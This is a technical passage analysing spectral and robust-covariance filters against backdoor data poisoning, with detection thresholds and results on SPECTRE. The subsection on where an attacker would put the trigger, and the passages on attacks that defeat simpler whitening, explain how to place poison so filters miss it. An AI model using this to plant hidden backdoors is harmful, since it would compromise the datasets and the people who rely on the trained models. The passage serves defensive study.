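The estimator of Minsker and Wang is even less suitable for whitening. Its low-rank penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every eigenvalue and sets the small ones to zero. If the constants are set to one, this amount is about 6 here, so the estimated variance in the poisoned direction would be zero.

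An absolute bound is least informative about the directions with the smallest variance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that these directions receive the largest weights in the Mahalanobis distance.

Changing units does not help. Relative error is the absolute error after whitening by the true Σ, and the whitened data have variance one in every direction. Their effective rank is therefore the full dimension, 2,048, so the advantage of low effective rank is lost.

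Reducing the sampling term to an absolute error of 0.1 would take about 8 million examples, and the poison term would still be 15 at ε = 5%. Pooling 100 classes reduces the sampling term to about 1.3 and the poison term to about 0.4. Their sum still exceeds the clean variance of 1, so the relative bound of 45% from the ordinary dimension count remains more useful.

### What low effective rank does support

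The bounds are informative about directions with large variance. Ignoring constants, a total error of 28 in the running example means that the estimated top direction must have a variance of at least 44. This is useful for robust principal component analysis and for describing where most of the clean variation lies.

The error of robust mean estimates also depends on the effective rank. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses a polynomial-time estimator with this property that does not require Σ. Given an upper bound on the largest variance, its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. In the running example, sampling error moves the estimated mean by about √(820/500) = 1.3 units in total, and poison can add about 2.2, a shift that is small only compared with the standard deviations of the top directions.

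These methods can detect poison in a high-variance direction. A shift of 6 clean standard deviations along the top direction moves the poison 60 units and raises the class's variance there from 100 to 271. A robust estimate within 28 of the true value would reveal the difference. But the original top-direction filter already finds such poison without a robust covariance estimate.

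## What the shortcuts cost in detection power and in guarantees

Even a defender who knew the clean covariance exactly could miss the poison, because 500 examples vary by chance in every whitened direction. Random-matrix theory gives the smallest poison shift that can be distinguished from this variation. We can use this detection threshold to compare projection, shrinkage and pooling.

### The threshold when the covariance is known

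After whitening by the true Σ, clean data have variance one in every direction, and the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² along one of them. In a sample of n examples, chance alone spreads the estimated variances up to (1 + √(d/n))². The poisoned direction emerges from this range only if

ε(1 − ε)Δ² > √(d/n).

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this transition for complex-valued normal data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Sakuma and Valeau (2026) state the general form in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* and credit it to Baik and Silverstein. The largest sample variance settles at a predictable value outside the noise range above the threshold, but below it settles at the edge of that range and carries no information about the extra variance. These results hold in the limit where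 n and d grow at a fixed ratio, so with 500 examples the change is gradual.

Solving for the shift gives a detection threshold of

Δ = (d/n)^(1/4) / √(ε(1 − ε)).

The table applies this to 500 examples with 5% poison. The last column shows what the sample variance along the running example's poisoned direction would be.

| Dimensions | Detection threshold | Largest variance from noise alone | Poisoned direction, Δ = 6 |
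|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.44 | projected away |
| 50 | 2.6 | 1.73 | 2.87 |
| 2,048 | 6.5 | 9.14 | hidden in the noise |

The shift of 6 is too small to detect in all 2,048 dimensions but easily large enough in 50. At k = 20 the threshold is lower still, but the projection has already discarded the poisoned direction. The result at k = 50 is slightly optimistic because it assumes the defender keeps the whole shift. The top 50 directions estimated from 500 examples contain about 60% of the squared shift. If the clean variance along the surviving part is still about 1, the shift falls from 6 to 4.6, still above the threshold.

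The projection has to come before the whitening. If the defender whitens all 2,048 dimensions first, the 50 leading directions that the projection keeps will be mostly noise.

At a fixed poison fraction, halving the threshold takes 16 times as many examples. The running example is close to the threshold, however, so in full dimension a shift of 6 would exceed it if the class had just over 700 examples and the same poison fraction.

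If the attacker instead plants a fixed number m of examples, and m is small compared with n, the threshold is about (dn)^(1/4)/√m. This threshold rises as clean examples join the class, because they dilute the poison faster than they reduce the noise.

### Squared length has no threshold

Scoring whitened examples by squared length does not require finding a direction, so detection power declines steadily with dimension, with no sudden transition. A shift of 6 raises the average score by 3.6 standard deviations of the clean scores in 50 dimensions, but by only 0.56 in 2,048.

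These figures translate into different numbers of deletions. Suppose the defender knows the clean mean and covariance and deletes the 38 highest-scoring examples.

| Score | Poison caught in 50 dimensions | Poison caught in 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Top direction | all 25 | about 2 |
| Squared length | about 21 | about 5 |

A random draw would catch about two of the 25 poisoned examples. Squared length is therefore the better score below the threshold, though it still misses 20 of them. Above the threshold, the top direction is better because it ignores the noise in the other 49 dimensions.

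### The price of estimating the covariance

Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, calculate how the threshold changes when the whitening matrix is estimated from N separate clean examples. Their result is meant for radar, sonar and similar applications, where an engineer can record noise before a signal arrives. Their theorem assumes normal data and requires N to exceed the dimension.

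Write c for d/n and y for d/N. The poison then has to satisfy

ε(1 − ε)Δ² > (y + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

This compact form appears in *Local Asymptotic Normality of the spectrum of high-dimensional spiked F-ratios* (2014) and agrees numerically with Nadakuditi and Silverstein's longer expression. As N grows, y goes to zero and the right-hand side returns to √(d/n). As N falls towards the dimension, the right-hand side goes to infinity, because the sample covariance of the clean examples becomes nearly singular and its inverse is a very poor estimate. *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (2015) derives the same boundary and describes the transition as universal.

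The table gives the detection threshold for a suspect class of 500 examples with 5% poison.

| Separate clean examples | 20 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 7.2 | no inverse |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.5 | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 50,000 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| covariance known | 2.05 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

At k = 50, estimating the covariance from 500 clean examples raises the threshold from 2.6 to 3.5, so a shift of 6 is still detectable. With only 100 clean examples, the threshold is 7.2, and the defender would miss the poison even though the projection preserved the shift.

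Pooling 100 classes supplies about 50,000 examples, which almost eliminates the loss of detection power from estimating the covariance. The threshold in full dimension is 6.7, compared with 6.5 for a known covariance. But the shift in the running example is 6, so pooling alone does not reveal the poisoned direction. The remaining noise comes from the 500 examples of the suspect class, and more examples from other classes would not reduce it.

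Detection is much harder for a defender with barely enough clean data. *A Sample-Deficient Analysis of the Leading Generalized Eigenvalue* (Dharmawansa, Atapattu and colleagues, 2023) covers the case in which there are fewer suspect examples than dimensions, as there are here. If the number of clean examples only equals the dimension, the largest whitened variance loses all detection power as the dimension grows, unless the extra variance from the signal grows in proportion to the dimension. For the running example in full dimension, 2,500 clean examples would give a threshold of about 15.

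Real filters also break the independence that these formulas assume. SPECTRE estimates the covariance from the same class that it scores. Suppose its robust estimator keeps 475 examples in 50 dimensions and deletes 25 clean ones. The kept examples would have an average squared length of about 50 and the deleted ones about 56, only because the deleted ones did not contribute to the estimate. Deletion therefore makes an example look more unusual, which helps if the example is poisoned but partly hides the error if it is clean. The threshold of 3.5 is only a rough guide for such a filter. Pooling comes closer to independence because 99% of the residuals come from other classes.

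### How shrinkage moves the threshold

With an unlimited sample and a known Σ, shrinkage could only make poison harder to detect with the top-direction score. With 500 examples, it also helps by reducing how much whitening amplifies the many low-variance directions, which under full whitening contribute as much noise as the others.

Let tⱼ be the clean variance along the jth principal direction after whitening by the shrunk Σ, and let a be the total variance along the poisoned direction, poison included. The standard extension of the threshold to unequal variances requires a to exceed every tⱼ and

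[(t₁/(a − t₁))² + … + (t_d/(a − t_d))²] / n < 1.

If every tⱼ equals one, this reduces to the earlier condition. The table gives the resulting detection thresholds for 500 examples in all 2,048 dimensions, with 5% poison.

| Clean variance along the shift | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (top direction) | 6.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 (hundredth direction) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
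| 0.049 (last direction) | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

With ρ = 0.3, the threshold falls along roughly the first 490 principal directions and rises along the other 1,560. The poison in the running example lies along the hundredth direction, so its shift of 6 is now above the threshold without any projection. The margin is narrow, because the poisoned direction would reach a sample variance of about 6.6 and noise alone reaches 6.2.

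Shrinkage therefore acts as a gradual version of projection: it reduces detection power in low-variance directions and increases it elsewhere. The calculation needs a nearly exact Σ. Shrinking the class's own sample covariance does not work, because the poisoned examples have already distorted that matrix. A defender could instead shrink the covariance pooled from 100 classes. If the classes shared a covariance, this should detect the poison in the running example in full dimension, which neither pooling nor shrinkage does alone.

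### Where an attacker would put the trigger

Projection and shrinkage both lose detection power in low-variance directions, and a well-informed attacker has reason to choose those directions. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear classifiers trained on two normally distributed classes with a shared covariance. It proves that, for squared loss, a trigger of fixed length has the most influence along the direction of least variance. Experiments with ResNet-18, a deep network, on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern.

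In the running example, the clean standard deviation along the last principal direction is 0.22, so an attacker could produce a shift of 6 clean standard deviations there with a displacement of 1.3 units. Projection to 50 dimensions would discard this shift, and shrinkage with ρ = 0.3 would raise the detection threshold there from 6.5 to 11.6. Full whitening by a pooled covariance treats all directions equally, but its threshold is above 6 in all of them.

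Another of their results helps the defender. As the trigger gets stronger, its influence on the classifier during training peaks and then declines, because the network can classify strongly marked examples without adjusting much. For a trigger along a principal direction, their formula implies that ε(1 − ε)Δ² in the target class is at least 1 at the peak, if the attacker poisons at most a fifth of the training set. With 500 examples, the known-covariance threshold for this quantity is 0.32 in 50 dimensions and 2.02 in 2,048. An attacker who uses the most effective strength could therefore remain hidden in all 2,048 dimensions but not in a 50-dimensional space that contains the trigger. The formula applies to the inputs of a linear model, and hidden features may behave differently. An attacker can also use a less effective trigger to stay below the threshold.

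### Premises that the shortcuts break

The 2017 theorem on robust covariance estimation requires normally distributed clean data, about d²/ε² examples, and a space chosen independently of the sample. Whitening the suspect class also requires that the resulting matrix estimate that class's own covariance. The table shows how each shortcut fares in the running example, omitting constants and logarithms.

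| Premise | Projection to 50 dimensions | Shrinkage in full dimension | Pooling 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough examples at ε = 5% | Broken: 500 of 1 million | Broken: 500 of 1.7 billion | Broken: 50,000 of 1.7 billion |
| Normal clean data | Doubtful, especially in lower-ranked directions | Doubtful | Broken if class covariances differ |
| Subspace chosen independently of the poison | Broken | Kept | Kept |
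| Unbiased scaling of each direction | Kept, apart from estimation error | Broken deliberately | Broken if class covariances differ |
| Equal class covariances | Not needed | Not needed | Broken in trained networks |

The pooling column uses a poison fraction ε of 5%, although only 0.05% of the pooled data is poisoned, because overstating ε lowers the number of examples required. At the true fraction, the method would require about 17 trillion examples, far more than the estimators designed for rare poison need.

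Pooling can also make the residuals non-normal even when every class is normal. If half of the classes have variance 0.5 along some direction and the other half have variance 1.5, the pooled residuals have variance 1, but their average fourth power is 3.75, compared with 3 for normal data with the same variance. A filter that treats large fourth powers as a sign of poison could delete examples from the higher-variance classes.

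Sample splitting would repair the projection column for the clean examples but not for the poison.

### A guarantee for the complete filter

An accurate covariance estimate does not by itself prove that a filter deletes the poison. Wang and colleagues describe their theorem as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. It assumes the following:

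- The clean and poisoned feature vectors are independent draws from two normal distributions, and a share ε of the draws comes from the poisoned one.
- After whitening by the clean covariance, the variance of the poisoned group is at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is below 1.
- The poison shift Δ is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ).
- The sample size is at least a constant times d²/ε³, multiplied by powers of log(d/ε), and ε is small.

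For any whole number m, the filter then reduces the poison fraction from ε to at most a constant times ε^m, with probability at least 9/10. A larger m requires a larger constant in the condition on Δ.

The proof first shows that, after whitening with the robust estimator, the clean covariance differs from the identity by at most order ε log(1/ε). The poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along its own direction, which exceeds this error if Δ is large enough. The Davis–Kahan theorem on perturbed matrices then shows that the top direction of the whitened class nearly coincides with the poisoned one. The squared sine of the angle between them is at most a constant times (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/Δ⁴. Finally, the proof bounds the deletion cut-off along this direction by about √log(1/ε), so only the lower tail of the poisoned group falls below it.

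If we ignore its constant, the condition on Δ requires a shift of only about 2 for ε = 5% and ξ close to 1, and this does not grow with the dimension. The sample requirement is much harder to meet, at 34 billion examples for 2,048 features and 20 million for 50. Even in one dimension it is 8,000, so a class of 500 is too small for the theorem at any k. The running example also violates the condition on ξ, because its poisoned group has the same covariance as the clean data, which makes ξ exactly 1.

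The theorem assumes that the poison forms one normally distributed cluster, a much weaker attack than the arbitrary points the robust estimator tolerates. Its proof still uses that general estimator, so it also needs d² examples. The theorem analyses the top-direction score, whereas SPECTRE uses the quantum entropy score with α = 4. The spectral threshold suggests that 500 examples are enough for a shift of 6 in 50 dimensions. The gap between 500 and 20 million examples comes partly from the worst-case estimator and partly from the precision the proof requires.

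### Attacks that defeat simpler whitening

Wang and colleagues also construct a class that meets their conditions on the two groups but on which simpler filters fail. The clean data have the same large variance in every direction except one, where the variance is small. All the poisoned examples are at a single point along that direction.

Without whitening, the top direction is almost perpendicular to the poisoned direction. The poisoned examples project close to the centre of the class, so they get the lowest outlier scores and the filter deletes only clean examples. If 25 of 500 examples are poisoned and the filter deletes 38 clean ones, the poison fraction rises from 5% to 5.4%.

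Whitening by the ordinary covariance leaves the top direction random, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the poison. Scoring examples by squared length would not help either, because a group of identical examples inflates the covariance in its own direction, which reduces its length after whitening.

The construction proves that a guarantee under these conditions requires robust whitening. It does not predict how simpler filters perform on ordinary attacks, where poisoned feature vectors have some scatter and non-robust whitening sometimes works.

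### Detection when poison is scarce

Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE with very few poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. Each table cell gives the attack's success rate without a defence, then the number of poisoned images the filter removed.

| Attack | 62 poisoned | 31 poisoned | 15 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel trigger | 33.1%, 59 | 7.5%, 30 | 0.1%, 0 |
| Two pixel triggers | 1.7%, 59 | 0.2%, 25 | 0.0%, 0 |
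| Three pixel triggers | 1.0%, 57 | 0.1%, 0 | 0.0%, 0 |
| One periodic trigger | 74.4%, 62 | 31.8%, 28 | 0.3%, 0 |
| Two periodic triggers | 35.9%, 61 | 5.7%, 0 | 0.4%, 0 |
| Perturbed, limited total change | 85.6%, 62 | 5.1%, 31 | 1.8%, 0 |
| Perturbed, limited change per pixel | 47.2%, 62 | 2.4%, 31 | 1.7%, 0 |
| Altered by a generative network | 26.1%, 62 | 2.2%, 0 | 1.0%, 0 |

The filter tends to find nearly all of the poison or none of it, as one would expect near a threshold. With a known covariance in 50 dimensions, detection would require a shift of 2.9 for 62 poisoned images, 4.0 for 31 and 5.8 for 15. The actual shift probably shrinks as the number of poisoned images falls.

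When there were 15 poisoned images, the filter found none of them, but none of those attacks succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. Among the attacks in the table that the filter missed completely, the highest success rate was 5.7%. In some cases the filter detected poison that had no practical effect. For example, it removed 59 of the 62 poisoned images in an attack that used two pixel triggers and succeeded only 1.7% of the time.

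This safety margin is specific to these attacks and this network, and it disappears for some other pairs of source and target classes. In the additional tests with a single pixel trigger, for all nine pairs, the filter removed at least 493 poisoned images when there were 500 and at least 118 when there were 125. When the attacker divided 125 images among three triggers, the filter removed fewer than half of them for five of the nine pairs. These five include the three near-total misses described earlier, and two of those three attacks worked more than half the time without a defence.

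A backdoor can also survive filtering when the groups of poisoned images are larger. With 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks and divided among three triggers, the filter missed 126, and the trigger still worked 58% of the time after retraining. With frogs labelled as birds, the filter missed 200 of 500, but the success rate fell to 5%. The number of poisoned images left behind is therefore a poor measure of the remaining danger unless the source and target classes stay the same.

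### Evidence from small classes

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, both have 500 training images per class, the same number as the running example. In their federated experiments, Wang and colleagues divided each dataset among 100 clients, so each client's average feature vector came from about five images of the target class. The server selected 50 clients per round, which gave SPECTRE 50 vectors to project to 32 dimensions. With so few vectors for that many dimensions, even clean, normally distributed data would give variance estimates between 0.04 and 3.24 times the true values.

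With 15% of clients malicious, the backdoor ended up working 80% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 55% on Tiny ImageNet despite SPECTRE. With 45% malicious, the rates were 85% and 68%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to leakage, in which a few malicious clients escape the filter in each round and their effect accumulates over a long training run. These figures do not measure how much poison one pass of the filter removes.

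The paper's own defence uses the same filter to select clients for a second network and stops training that network early. With 15% of clients malicious, it reduced the attack success rates to 7.7% on CIFAR-100 and 7.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The filter was therefore still useful, though the experiment does not separate its effect from that of early stopping.

The smallest classes come from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses ten images per class by default. Ordinary poisoning works badly at this size, and a backdoor added to one of the 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images succeeded only 15% of the time. The paper's main attack instead adjusts the trigger repeatedly during distillation and succeeded nearly every time in most settings.

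The table gives SPECTRE's accuracy on the target class for two network types and two distillation methods, dataset distillation (DD) and dataset condensation (DC). Each test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned distilled images, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | AlexNet, DD | AlexNet, DC | ConvNet, DD | ConvNet, DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
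| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

The average score is 61%, and eight of the 16 results are no better than guessing. With so few images, a score of 60% or 70% is also hard to distinguish from luck. Other detectors did no better. The shared-variation detector of Tang and colleagues did not flag the target class in any setting, and the original top-direction filter gave poisoned images a lower average score than clean ones in 11 of 16 settings.

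Class size is only one possible cause of these failures. Half of the tested images were poisoned, and at that fraction a robust estimator cannot identify which group is clean. The attack also used optimisation to spread the trigger through synthetic images instead of stamping it onto photographs. The results show that SPECTRE is unreliable against this attack, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a class of 500 photographs with 5% poison.

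None of these experiments varies the class size while keeping the network, attack and poison fraction fixed. The earlier tests on traffic signs and on models of program code used other detectors, so they do not show how class size affects robust whitening.

The known-covariance formula predicts that the outcome of such a test would depend on whether the experimenter keeps the number or the fraction of poisoned images constant. With 31 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones and k = 50, the detection threshold is 4.0. Reducing the clean images to 500 while keeping all 31 poisoned ones would lower it to 2.4. Keeping the poison fraction the same would leave only about three poisoned images and raise the threshold to 7.2. These figures don't account for error in estimating the covariance, which would be larger for the smaller class in both cases.
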